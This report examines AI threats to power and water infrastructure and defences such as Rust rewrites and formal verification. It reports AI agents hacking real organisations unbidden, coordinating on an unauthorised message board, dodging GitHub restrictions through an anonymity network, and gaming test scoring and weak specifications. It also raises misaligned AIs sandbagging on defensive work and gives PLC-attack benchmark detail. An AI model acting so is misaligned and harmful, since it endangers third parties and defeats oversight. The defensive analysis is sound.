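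The study's main limitation is that Frenos tested plans, not attacks. The models worked from information the researchers supplied, with no real plant involved, and sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have. Frenos says the study doesn't show that AI can choose targets or carry out attacks without human direction. The success rate for the whole task is therefore at most the 90 per cent achieved in planning, and probably much lower.

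Defenders can use the same ability. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how researchers at a US national laboratory used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant, in far less time than it would otherwise have taken.

### What criminals and spies have done with AI

Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Together, the account holders had used AI at every stage of an attack listed in a standard catalogue of hacking methods, from reconnaissance to the final damage. Anthropic chose accounts with detailed evidence, so the sample doesn't show how common each use is.

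An intrusion at a water and drainage utility serving Monterrey, Mexico, in January 2026 is the clearest documented case of AI leading an attacker towards operational technology (OT). It was part of a campaign against Mexican government organisations by an unknown attacker, who used Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's models to process the stolen data. Dragos examined more than 350 files from the campaign, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that the attacker had shown no earlier interest in OT and little knowledge of it.

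After the attacker broke into the utility's office network, Claude explored it and found a server that linked the office to the industrial systems. It recognised the server's importance even though the attacker had given it no industrial background, then read the manufacturer's documentation and drew up lists of likely passwords. The attacker then told Claude to attack the server, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026). None of the passwords worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker got any further.

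Dragos concludes that the AI made the attack faster but added no new industrial techniques. Claude wrote a 17,000-line attack program and improved it during the intrusion, doing days or weeks of work in hours. It also gave the attacker, who was looking for data to steal, a reason to look at the water system. A decent password stopped the attempt, but many utilities don't have one. The controller hijacked at Aliquippa in 2023 still had its factory password.

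Claude's ability to recognise the valuable server would be just as useful to a misaligned AI, which would not have to wait for instructions.

A second warning came in August 2026 from five American agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA). In *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), they say that unnamed attackers are using AI to write scripts that pose as ordinary monitoring tools but can read and change data on the controllers. The German company Siemens makes these PLCs, which factories, energy companies and water utilities use. The attackers look for poorly protected controllers that are reachable from the internet, then exploit known flaws or default passwords. Their targets include safety controllers, which shut a process down when it becomes dangerous.

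The agencies believe the attackers are exploring sites and practising, probably to prepare for later disruption. They say equipment damage and accidents could happen, but describe no case in which these attackers caused either. They also say that AI has dramatically reduced the expertise and time needed to write such tools. This is a judgement, not a measurement, but it fits what Dragos saw in Monterrey.

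Attackers don't need AI to do harm through controllers exposed to the internet. Iranian-affiliated hackers used such controllers to cause downtime and financial losses at American infrastructure companies, according to *US cybersecurity agency issues an urgent alert* (Tom's Hardware).

### AI agents that acted without permission

In 2026 several developers and testers disclosed that their AI agents had attacked real systems that nobody had told them to attack. These incidents are closer to misalignment than Monterrey was, because nobody wanted the attacks.

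In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. METR's investigation, published in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored.

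Nobody intended the agents to pursue that goal, so the incident fits the definition of misalignment. But the goal was narrow, tied to doing well on a test, and METR's account gives no reason to think the agents wanted to keep control of Hugging Face. Their coordination is more worrying for infrastructure, because GovAI's argument about the US grid depends on how hard it is to organise many attackers at once, and hundreds of agents organised themselves without being asked. However, they attacked a single company rather than hundreds of utilities.

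The same month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). The models were doing hacking exercises, so they most likely continued the exercise against the wrong computers. If so, the incident is evidence that containment was poor and that the models didn't stop at the boundary of the test, but only weak evidence that they had goals of their own.

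AISI had a similar experience. It says agents began acting against real targets on the internet while it was comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models in 122 runs. AISI called this "sustained, potentially harmful activity directed at real people", according to CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more 'unsanctioned' model hacks*. An agent also triggered AISI's security monitoring on 28 July by using an anonymity network to get around restrictions on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

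MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of noticing unusual data transfers and found no resulting real-world harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking, so the agents had not escaped. But they were told to solve challenges inside a simulation, and getting around GitHub's restrictions went well beyond that.

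The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026) that OpenAI's agents also probed US government websites over the summer. Probing a website can be a step towards almost any goal, so it is very weak evidence about motive. It is also far from controlling the service behind the site.

None of these agents tried to seize and hold a power grid, a water system or any other infrastructure. This is limited evidence that today's models don't pursue that goal when given the chance. The agents were working on short tests that gave them little reason to want a power grid, and an AI that was waiting for a better opportunity would also leave no incident to report. The incidents do weaken the assumption that an AI will attack outside systems only if a person tells it to.

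### From a plan to a physical effect

To cause harm after breaking into a plant's network, an attacker must also know which value controls which pump, how the process will respond and what will push it back to normal. The same pump command may have a readable name on one make of PLC and only a number on another. The control program may overwrite a changed value moments later, or the change may not affect the process at all.

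*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured this step directly. It connected four commercial PLCs to simulations of four physical processes and gave AI agents from five model families network access to a controller. Each agent received a description of the process and a harmful objective, but had to work out for itself how to communicate with the controller and which values mattered. To succeed, it had to keep the simulated process in the harmful state for a set time. *PLCBench* scored the result from independent records rather than the agent's claims.

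The agents succeeded in 75 of 240 runs (31 per cent), and at least once with every combination of controller and process. In 98 runs the agent never read valid data from the controller. In another 62 it changed a value that the process depended on but failed to reach or maintain the harmful state.

Among runs that changed a relevant value, the success rate rose from 44 to 64 per cent when the agent received more detailed readings of the process. Keeping process data and engineering documents away from intruders may therefore reduce the damage they can do, even after they reach a controller. The 98 runs failed at communicating with an unfamiliar controller, which is mostly a software problem and is likely to get easier as models improve.

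A real attack would be harder in some ways and easier in others. The agents in PLCBench started with access to the controller, which the attacker in Monterrey never got, and their target was a simplified simulation. But the researchers barred them from reprogramming the controller or running a program that kept reapplying their changes, and a real attacker would have no such rules.

An attacker's lack of process knowledge protects a plant much better against lasting control than against disruption. Industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected traffic and commands, so even a failed attack may interrupt a service, as Sabin notes. Damaging a simple process takes little expertise. In France, hackers tampered with supermarket refrigeration systems, spoiling food and starting fires, according to Yeni Şafak. But to keep a power grid running for its own purposes, an attacker would need to understand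 the process nearly as well as the grid's operators do.

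## What would rewriting code in memory-safe languages prevent?

The AI agents in the PLCBench tests started with access to a controller. Outside a laboratory, an attacker would first have to gain that access, for example through a flaw that lets an outsider corrupt a program's memory. According to Wallach (2026), *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, such flaws make up roughly 70 per cent of the reported vulnerabilities in critical software such as Google Chrome and Microsoft Windows. Wallach manages a programme at DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, that aims to translate old C code automatically into the memory-safe language Rust.

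### Two ways to corrupt memory

The oversized station name was a buffer overflow. Wallach gives another example, a short C program that checks a password. It sets aside 8 bytes for the user's input and stores a flag next to them that stays at 0 until the user enters the right password.

Suppose an intruder types twelve letters. The first eight fill the space and the other four overwrite the flag, so it is no longer 0. The program finds that the input doesn't match the password and leaves the flag unchanged. It then checks the flag and lets the intruder in because the value isn't 0. Even the correct eight-character password overflows by one byte, because C adds a zero to mark the end of a text. That zero overwrites a flag that is already 0, so ordinary users would never notice the flaw.

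Rust catches overflows because each array or piece of text carries its own length, and the program compares every access with that length. The compiler can reject an overflow before the program runs only if it can work out which position will be accessed. Most overflows depend on what a user sends, so the check happens while the program runs.

In a use-after-free, a program uses memory it has already freed. For example, a control server might keep a record of each logged-in operator, including her permissions. When she logs out, the server frees the record's memory, but a list of pending commands still holds its address. An attacker then sends a message the same size as the record, and the server stores it in the freed space. When the next pending command runs, the server reads the attacker's bytes at that address as the operator's permissions.

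Rust's ownership rules prevent this before the program runs. Every piece of data has exactly one owner, and the program frees the data when the owner goes out of use. Other parts of the program may borrow the data, but the compiler checks that no borrower outlasts the owner. The list of pending commands would outlast the record it borrowed, so the server's code would not compile. The compiler also prevents one part of a program from changing data while another part is borrowing it, which rules out many related mistakes.

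The difference between the two protections matters for a power plant because a Rust program with an overflow bug can still end up running there, and an attacker can make it crash. A crash doesn't help an attacker who wants lasting control, but it may be enough for one who only wants disruption. Wallach notes that a Rust program that stopped when an expected value was missing led to an outage at the internet company Cloudflare in November 2025.

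### What "unsafe" blocks leave exposed

A program that controls hardware directly or uses a library written in C must follow raw memory addresses, which the compiler can't check. Rust allows this only inside blocks that the programmer marks "unsafe". The compiler still checks everything else, including most of the code in those blocks, but the programmer has to make sure the raw addresses are valid.

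Code rewritten in Rust can still misuse memory when it calls a C library. The team behind Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, moved it to Rust in May 2026, mostly with AI. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes new code that asked a C library to close a channel between two programs. The library closes such channels a moment later and needs the memory until then. Rust's ownership rules freed the memory at once because the compiler couldn't track what the library was doing with the address. The library would have used the freed memory and then freed it again. The code compiled, but a second AI caught the mistake while reviewing the change.

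Google had a similar near miss in Android, its phone operating system. In *Rust in Android*, Vander Stoep (2025), who works on Android security, describes a buffer overflow in unsafe Rust code that his colleagues found before release. Android's memory allocator places guard areas around large blocks of memory, so the overflow would have caused a crash rather than let an attacker exploit it.

About 4 per cent of Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or some 200,000 lines, are in unsafe blocks. If those lines had as many memory flaws as Google's C and C++ code, which has had about one per 1,000 lines, they would contain around 200, but Google has found one. Unsafe Rust is a much smaller risk than C, at least when a company reviews it as closely as Google does.

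Recent Apple and Arm chips can protect C code without a rewrite by labeling each block of memory and halting a program that writes across the boundary between two labels. As Wallach points out, this doesn't protect the computers people already have.

### What happened at Google

Google began writing new parts of Android in Rust and left most of the old code in place. Memory vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). In 2025 they made up less than 20 per cent of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time.

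Vander Stoep estimates 0.2 memory flaws per million lines of Rust, against about 1,000 per million lines of C and C++. The Rust figure is based on a single flaw that his colleagues caught, so the true rate could easily be five times higher, though that would still be about a thousandth of the rate for C. A bigger problem is that the C code is older, so researchers and attackers have searched it for far longer and found more of its flaws. The thousandfold gap is therefore probably too large, but the extra years of searching are unlikely to explain all of it.

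Using Rust also saved Google work. Programmers rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones, and reviewers spent 25 per cent less time on Rust. A company that makes control equipment might therefore be able to write safer new software without taking longer, although Google's programmers are hardly typical.

Rust adoption is at an earlier stage in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on most servers and many industrial devices. Google shipped its first production driver in Rust with version 6.12 of Android's kernel, but one driver is too little code to measure a flaw rate. Kernel code also needs unsafe blocks because it works directly with hardware. Kernel developers write a comment beside each block stating the rules that other programmers must follow, but the compiler doesn't enforce them.

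Android's memory-safety numbers improved because Google writes a lot of new code every year and sends it to phones that are replaced often. A substation may run the same program for decades, so somebody would have to translate the old code to protect it with Rust.

### Translating C automatically

DARPA started TRACTOR, its programme for translating C to Rust, in June 2025 with six competing teams. The programme's stated aim is to produce Rust of the quality that a skilled Rust programmer would write. An older tool, C2Rust, does not meet that standard because it converts C line by line and keeps the raw addresses. *ORBIT* (2026), a paper on a newer AI-based translator, found that on average about 70 per cent of the lines in C2Rust's output were unsafe, so translating this way adds very little memory safety.

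In the first round, the teams translated 150 small C programs. They got 82.2 per cent right on average, and individual teams ranged from 48.0 to 98.7 per cent, according to results relayed in *ORBIT*. The second round has harder programs of 150 to 3,000 lines, which manage memory by hand and pass raw addresses around. Intel's team published its own results in August 2026 in *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026). With Claude Sonnet 4.6, its tool got 73 of 80 programs fully right at the first attempt, and 75 when it could see test results and try again. The first number is the better guide to performance in the official evaluation, which withholds its tests from the translators.

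These scores need careful interpretation because the evaluators chose programs to suit the current state of the art. In *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators*, Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues (2026) report removing inline assembly (instructions written directly for the processor), concurrency and some tangled data structures. Control equipment contains a lot of code like this. Arvinte and Cornelius treat firmware as an open problem because a program that calls low-level hardware libraries can't be entirely safe Rust, and some small devices don't support Rust.

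Counting unsafe code is also harder than it sounds. One team's translation contained a safe function and an unsafe wrapper that was supposed to call it, but the wrapper did all the work itself and never called the safe function.

Intel also used AI to translate a larger program, a version of git, the tool programmers use to track changes. Its 112,000 lines of C became 116,000 lines of Rust with no unsafe blocks. The AI translated about 4,600 pieces at 55 cents each, for a total of roughly $2,500. The result compiled, but some of its commands crashed immediately. In one place the AI had compared the addresses of two objects instead of their contents, and it had left several file functions as empty stubs. In eight hours, and for another $6.50, a developer working with an AI assistant fixed enough of these problems to run the official benchmark script. The researchers confirmed identical output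 for only one command, on one set of files.

### A hundred million lines for $100 million

*The Great Refactor* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes rewriting code in a memory-safe language on a national scale. A non-profit with tens of engineers would use AI to translate 100 million lines of open-source code into Rust before 2030, for about $100 million. It would start with libraries that many programs share but few people maintain, especially those that read complicated files or handle network traffic. Its staff would check the translations and persuade maintainers and major users to adopt them. Most of the money would come from the US government and perhaps a third from technology companies.

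IFP expects the rewrite to save about $2 billion. It assumes that an exploited flaw costs $4.8 million on average, that attackers exploit 0.5 per cent of flaws, that a repair costs $3,000 and that 70 per cent of flaws are memory flaws. It doesn't say how many flaws the code contains, but the number can be estimated from these figures. The expected cost of a flaw is $27,000, made up of $24,000 from exploitation (0.5 per cent of $4.8 million) and $3,000 for the repair. Because only 70 per cent of flaws are memory flaws, the saving averages $18,900 for each flaw in the original code. To save $2 billion, the 100 million lines would need to contain a little over 100,000 flaws, or about one per 1,000 lines.

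Android's record suggests that this density is reasonable. Its C and C++ code had about one memory flaw per 1,000 lines, not counting other kinds of flaws. But that number covers flaws that Google has already fixed, and a rewrite can only prevent the ones that remain. A library that researchers have searched for twenty years may have far fewer left. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Saving |
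| --- | --- |
| One flaw of any kind per 1,000 lines | $1.9 billion |
| One memory flaw per 1,000 lines, as in Android's history | $2.7 billion |
| One flaw of any kind per 10,000 lines | $0.19 billion |
| Half of users install the new versions | $0.95 billion |
| Attackers exploit 5 per cent of flaws | $17 billion |

The project would still pay for itself at one flaw per 18,900 lines. So the case for it doesn't depend on the $2 billion figure being right, provided that the translation works and people install the translated code.

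The 0.5 per cent is the input most likely to change. Attackers leave most flaws alone partly because turning one into a working attack takes skilled labour, and AI systems are getting good at that work. The average cost per flaw is also an odd input, because a few attacks can do far more damage than the rest. IFP itself mentions attacks such as WannaCry, a worm that spread worldwide in 2017, with damage in the billions. Preventing one of those would repay the whole project twenty times over, though a thousand ordinary flaws might cause no noticeable loss.

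The proposal covers open-source libraries, but equipment makers own much of the software in a plant. Some of that software contains open-source libraries, so a utility could benefit, but only after the maker adopted the new library and the utility installed the update. Many utilities are slow to install updates.

### Bun, and why checking is now the slow step

In 2025, a dollar a line looked like an optimistic price for rewriting code. Wallach cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion to rewrite a billion lines, or $1,000 a line. In May 2026, Sumner, the creator of Bun, had Anthropic's Claude translate Bun's 535,496 lines in 11 days. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, some writing code and others checking it for mistakes. At Anthropic's public prices, the computing would have cost about $165,000, or 31 cents a line. At that rate, 100 million lines would cost $31 million.

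How far the cost has fallen depends on the comparison. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. At $250,000 each, that comes to $1.40 a line, so AI made the work about four or five times cheaper and more than thirty times faster. The $1,000 estimate probably includes testing, certification and installation, which AI has sped up much less. Sumner also works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and wanted to show off its model. An outside programmer, Willison (2026), confirmed that the new code is in use when he found hundreds of references to Rust files in his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

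Bun's original language was Zig, not C, though Zig also leaves programmers to manage memory themselves. A more important difference from the code in a typical plant is that Bun had about 60,000 tests, which make more than a million separate checks. The tests were written in a language that didn't change in the translation, so Sumner could run them on both the old program and the new one.

Even so, the tests missed 19 mistakes that users or developers found later. In one, the old program updated some data inside a check that ran in every version. The equivalent Rust check runs in the developers' version but is left out of the finished product to save time, so the finished product never made the update. At Bun's rate, translating 100 million lines would introduce about 3,500 such mistakes, even with tests as thorough as Bun's.

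Checking continued long after the translation. After Sumner merged the new code, his team ran 11 rounds of AI security review and fed random input to Bun's file-reading code 100 billion times, which led to around 15 fixes. On 8 July, eight weeks after the merge, the Rust version was still available to ordinary users only as a preview.

Wallach says that evidence that a translation behaves like the original is harder to produce than the translation, and that old code often has no good tests. For such code, the program is the only description of what it should do, including its mistakes. Small differences are easy to introduce. One of the translations in *ORBIT* failed because the C code had implicitly done a calculation at double precision and the Rust version did it at single precision. In a protective relay, a difference like that could change the current at which a breaker opens.

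A perfect copy of a flawed program would keep the flaw, so a useful translation has to behave differently on the inputs an attacker would send. Someone has to decide what the program should do instead, such as crash, report an error or ignore the input, and other equipment may depend on that choice. Okhravi and colleagues leave known cases of this kind out of their automatic scoring and assess them separately.

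IFP would choose neglected libraries that nevertheless have enough tests to check a translation. Those two conditions tend to conflict, because maintainers with no time for security seldom have time to write tests. AI can help write them. Arvinte and Cornelius had Claude Mythos Preview write tests for 68 small C libraries. On average the tests exercised 88 per cent of the branches, the points where a program can take different paths, for about $13 a library. But no library had more than 3,500 lines, and a test can exercise a branch without trying the input that makes it fail. A mathematical proof would cover every input, but for most old code nobody has written down what to prove.

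If IFP spends 70 per cent of its budget on staff, as it plans, it can pay for about 350 person-years at $200,000 each. Each person would have to finish about 1,100 lines every working day for five years. A person could read that much Rust in a day, but comparing it with the original and settling disagreements with maintainers would take much longer, so the staff would have to rely on automatic checks for most of the code.

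### An attacker with twenty flaws

Suppose rewriting removed every memory flaw from a utility's software, and an AI preparing an attack already knew of 20 flaws, each enough by itself to get it into the network. If 70 per cent of them were memory flaws, 14 would stop working, but the AI could still get in with any one of the other 6.

If each of the n flaws an attacker holds has an independent 0.7 probability of being a memory flaw, the rewrite removes all of them with probability 0.7^n.

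| Usable flaws held | Average number left | Chance that none is left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 49% |
| 5 | 1.5 | 17% |
| 10 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 20 | 6 | 0.08% |

The rewrite would have to remove about 97 per cent of all usable flaws to have an even chance of stopping the attacker with 20 flaws, and memory safety alone can't remove that many.

Real attacks often need more than one flaw. GPT-6 Astra, for example, would have needed a second flaw to escape the browser's sandbox. Suppose an attacker must get through two layers and has ten flaws for each. The probability that it still has at least one for each layer after the rewrite is about 94 per cent. If it started with only two per layer, the probability would be 26 per cent. Rewriting therefore helps much more when attackers have few flaws, and AI systems that find new flaws quickly make such a shortage less likely.

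The calculation treats all flaws as equally useful to an attacker, which understates the benefit of Rust. Memory flaws often let an attacker run any code it likes, and Vander Stoep points out that attackers can chain them to get around other defences. Many of the remaining flaws are less serious, such as a mistake in checking permissions that might expose one customer's bills but offer no way into the control network. Others are just as bad. Wallach warns that a program that misreads its input is dangerous in any language, because other software bases security decisions on the result. In the worst cases, the program passes part of the input to a database as a command.

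An AI trying to black out 100 million people would need many intrusions, so a 70 per cent cut in flaws could matter a great deal. If the utilities ran different software, the AI would need flaws for each, and would have none for many of the smaller targets. Where they share a library, one remaining flaw may let the AI into all of them, which is a good reason to rewrite shared libraries first. In either case, a rewrite in Rust would not stop the AI from trying default passwords or sending commands to controllers that don't check who sent them.

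## What can formal verification guarantee, and what does it leave open?

Rewriting a program in Rust removes most of its memory flaws, but the new program can still have logic errors, such as opening the wrong circuit breaker. Formal verification can rule out any mistake that engineers can describe precisely. However, each program has to be verified separately, and until recently verifying even a small one took experts years.

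### Two breakers and a proof

Suppose two power lines, A and B, supply a town, and each has a breaker. A controller accepts commands to open or close either breaker. The town must never lose both lines, so the engineers write a specification that at least one breaker is closed at all times. Their program always obeys a command to close a breaker, but opens one only if the other is closed.

Testing can't show that the program meets the specification, because there are 4^20, or about 1.1 trillion, different sequences of 20 commands, and an attacker could send a longer one. A proof covers all of them by considering one command at a time. The specification holds at the start because both breakers are closed. If it holds before a command, it also holds afterward, because the program opens A only when B is closed, and B stays closed. The same is true with A and B swapped, and a command to close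 a breaker leaves that breaker closed. The specification therefore holds after any sequence of commands, however long.

Proofs about real programs have many thousands of steps, and people make mistakes in them. Engineers therefore write the proof in a formal language and run a proof checker on it, a program that accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of logical rules. The core of the checker can be small because it only has to check proofs, not find them.

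In Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, the engineer supplies the whole proof. With other tools, such as Dafny, the engineer states what should be true at each point in the program and an automatic solver fills in the rest. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, reports that these solvers are brittle, and that renaming a variable can make a working proof fail.

### What seL4 cost

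The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system. It keeps other programs in separate compartments and controls which of them may exchange messages. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that seL4's designers proved it fully correct against its specification. The proof rules out buffer overflows and use-after-free errors. It also guarantees integrity and confidentiality, so a program in one compartment can't change or read another's data without permission.

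According to Donaldson, seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and its main proof has about 165,000 lines, or 19 lines of proof for each line of code. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, estimates in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for research proposals, that the effort was about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. At that rate, verifying the 100 million lines that the Institute for Progress wants to translate into Rust would take about 290,000 person-years.

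Larger programs may take more work per line to verify. Donaldson cites a study of seL4 and other large proofs which suggests that a proof's length grows with the square of the size of the statement it proves, so doubling the statement's size would quadruple the proof's length.

Changing a verified program also takes a lot of work. When the seL4 team added one feature to the kernel, updating the proofs took about a person-year. Utilities and their suppliers change software often, which limits the claim that proving a system correct is "the last patch you need," made by the formal-methods company Galois in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*. That claim holds only while nobody changes the program.

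Fisher and colleagues attribute part of the recent progress to writing code and its proof together, instead of trying to verify finished code. That approach is hard to apply to infrastructure, where almost all the code has already been written.

### The helicopter that hired hackers could not take over

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) tested whether verified software would withstand real attackers. Its researchers developed their tools on a small quadcopter, and Boeing engineers then applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. Fisher reports in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that a red team of professional penetration testers assessed both aircraft at the start of the programme and again later. In the researchers' own demonstration, an attack that worked on the unprotected quadcopter failed on the protected one.

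The protected aircraft used seL4 to keep their programs apart. For a test in August 2015, the seL4 developers put an ordinary copy of Linux in one compartment of the quadcopter and gave it to the red team to attack (Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*). Attackers could still interrupt the quadcopter's camera over its unprotected Wi-Fi link, but they could not reach the flight controls or the encryption component (Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017)).

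The helicopter's best-known test took place in Arizona in February 2017. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that a safety pilot was on board but did not touch the controls. During the flight, rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick inserted during maintenance attacked the mission computer. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019) reports that the attack compromised some subsystems but could not affect the aircraft's safe operation. In August 2021 DARPA took the quadcopter to the hacker conference DEF CON and invited attendees to attack it. They also failed, according to Gernot (2021), who announced the result for the seL4 team.

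Most of this evidence comes from people who built or funded the system, and the attackers were human teams with limited time, not thousands of copies of a capable AI. But the attackers started with access to one of the aircraft's computers and still could not reach the controls. A utility should plan for intruders who already have that kind of access, because it can't keep every intruder off every machine.

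Keeping programs apart does not make the messages between them trustworthy. The Little Bird's camera could lock onto a point on the ground and calculate its coordinates, which the helicopter would then circle. seL4 can stop the camera software from altering the flight program, but it will deliver any coordinates that the camera has permission to send. Likewise, a plant might allow an analysis server to send target values to a PLC. An intruder on that server could send harmful values through the permitted channel unless other software limits what the PLC accepts.

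Few organisations have copied the approach. In April 2025, eight years after the Arizona flight, DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* reported that parts of the armed forces had adopted many of the tools but that security still depended on much broader adoption.

### Controllers and relays

According to Tan's MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), formal verification mostly protects kernels, compilers, cryptography and authorisation systems. Tan does not list controller or relay programs, although the control program in a PLC is a good candidate for proof because it repeats one short cycle and often works with a fixed number of on/off values.

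A model checker is an automatic tool that can explore every state such a program could reach. But the number of states doubles with each added on/off value. Twenty values give about a million states, and 60 give more than a billion billion, so engineers have to leave out detail or check the program in parts. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has developed PLCverif, a tool of this kind for PLC programs.

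A proof about a PLC's control program gives limited protection because an attacker who reaches the PLC can often replace the program. The proof also doesn't cover the firmware underneath, and it can't make the PLC check who sent a command if the manufacturer didn't build in that check.

ARIA therefore prefers verified components that utilities can add in front of old equipment, such as gateways for remote access. One of its example projects is a server for SSH, the protocol that administrators use to log in to machines remotely. The proof would show that no malformed message can corrupt the server's memory and that nobody gets a session without valid authentication. Such a server could protect an old PLC that accepts commands from anyone, as long as there was no other route to it. But the server would still let in an intruder with a stolen password. None of ARIA's six examples is a controller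 or relay program.

### AI systems that write proofs

Writing the proof is the slow part of verification, and AI systems are getting good at it. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark that gave off-the-shelf language models 12,504 specifications and asked them to write programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus, a verification tool for Rust, and 27 per cent in Lean. The proof checker identifies the failures, so engineers know which parts still need work. Without that check, even an 18 per cent failure rate would make the programs useless in a substation.

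The benchmark probably understates current AI ability, since Donaldson saw a sharp improvement in the models released in late 2025. With an AI's help, he quickly completed a sizeable proof in Lean, which he had never used. He also points to growing evidence that AI can repair proofs after someone changes the code, which would reduce the work that the seL4 team faced. He is less hopeful about fully automatic tools such as model checkers, because a clever AI can't reduce the number of states a system has.

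Most of the successes are on small tasks. Tan trained open models to write verified Dafny programs, rewarding them when the verifier accepted their work. On a first set of tasks, verified reward rose from 2.2 to 58.1 per cent, but some of this came from what Tan calls specification hacking, in which the models exploited weak specifications instead of solving the problem. For example, if the specification for a sorting program required only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returned an empty list would meet it. After Tan removed the tasks with weak specifications and let the models respond to the verifier's feedback, the pass rate rose from 9.7 to 31.1 per cent.

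Tan also built a test from a cryptography library that the messaging app Signal uses. Proofs in this test depend on many other parts of the project, and early results were weak. Verifying a utility's software would be more like this test than like the short tasks.

In May 2026 ARIA offered £20 million to find out how far AI can extend verification. It planned to give three to six teams £2.5 to £3.5 million each to build security software with machine-checked proofs. The teams work in eight-week sprints. In the seventh week, an independent red team that has watched all their work tries to break the result. Teams must publish their specifications and proofs.

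ARIA expects typical teams to have two to four people. A team of four that produced something comparable to seL4 in 15 months would have done it in five person-years, compared with 27 for seL4. The funded projects run until November 2027. In one of them, Keystone, Donaldson and colleagues at Imperial and the Swiss university EPFL aim to verify the software that runs large language models for many customers at once.

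### Trusting a proof from an untrusted AI

A utility might reasonably refuse to install control software written by an AI that could be misaligned. Proofs offer a way to use such software without trusting the AI, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. In the same way, anyone can confirm in seconds that 83 × 97 = 8,051, but finding those two factors from 8,051 takes longer. ARIA summarizes the benefit as "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". A proof checker applies the same rules whether the author was an expert, a careless student or an AI trying to deceive its users, and it rejects any proof with a gap.

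People still have to read the specification, but not the proof. CompCert is a verified C compiler, with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves like the original C. According to Donaldson, CompCert has 42,000 lines, of which 32,000 are proof. About 4,000 lines define the meaning of C, the machine's language and the languages in between. A sceptic would need to study only those definitions and the short statement of the theorem.

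Verified code is one of the few kinds of help that people could safely accept from an AI they suspect, because they can check the proof. Checking can't make the AI help, though. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), the commenter abramdemski points out that misaligned AIs asked to build defences could fail to produce them or produce poor versions. An AI could claim that it couldn't verify a gateway, and people who couldn't do the work themselves would struggle to tell whether that was true. Tom Davidson suggests in the same discussion that human experts could independently list the most promising defences and look for ones the AI had missed. That might catch an AI that hid an obvious idea, but not one that deliberately kept failing at a hard proof.

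### Attacks that nobody has listed

An AI that knows 20 flaws in a utility's software can still get in after engineers fix most of them. Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist at MIT, argues in *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* that verification can avoid this weakness because engineers don't have to list every possible attack in the specification.

A proof that a program meets its specification rules out code injection as long as the specification forbids at least one behaviour, even if the engineers never mentioned the technique or had never heard of it. Suppose some message let an attacker run arbitrary code on the program. The attacker could then use that code to carry out the forbidden behaviour. But the proof shows that no message leads to that behaviour, so no message can let an attacker run arbitrary code.

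Even a very weak specification can rule out a takeover. Chlipala's example is an internet service that adds positive numbers. If the service is proved to return only positive answers, nobody can take it over, because an attacker in control of it could make it return zero. The same applies to the breaker controller, since an attacker with full control of it could open both breakers.

The proof has to cover the actual code and the memory it uses, as seL4's does. The four-command argument about the breakers would not be enough by itself, because it treats the program as a list of rules. If programmers implemented those rules in C and introduced a buffer overflow, an attacker could take over the controller even though the argument was still correct.

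A weak specification also stops only an attacker who would gain complete control. Someone who could make the adding service return 7 instead of 5 would not violate the rule that answers must be positive. Chlipala notes that engineers sometimes overlook an entire kind of problem, such as secrets leaking through a program's response time. He also excludes systems that rely on a trained AI model for their main task, because nobody can prove in advance that the model won't behave unexpectedly.

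Formal verification is most useful against lasting control, which requires making a machine do what its owners never intended. It is less useful against disruption. For example, a breaker controller that freezes and ignores every command still meets the specification, because both breakers stay closed.

### When the specification is wrong

Engineers can add requirements as they notice what they have missed. In the table for the breaker controller, each row adds a requirement to those above it.

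| Requirement added | Attack it rules out | Attack that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one breaker stays closed | Opening both breakers through any sequence of commands | Freezing the controller |
| The controller acts on every valid command within a second | Freezing the controller | Opening A at a busy hour, so that B overloads |
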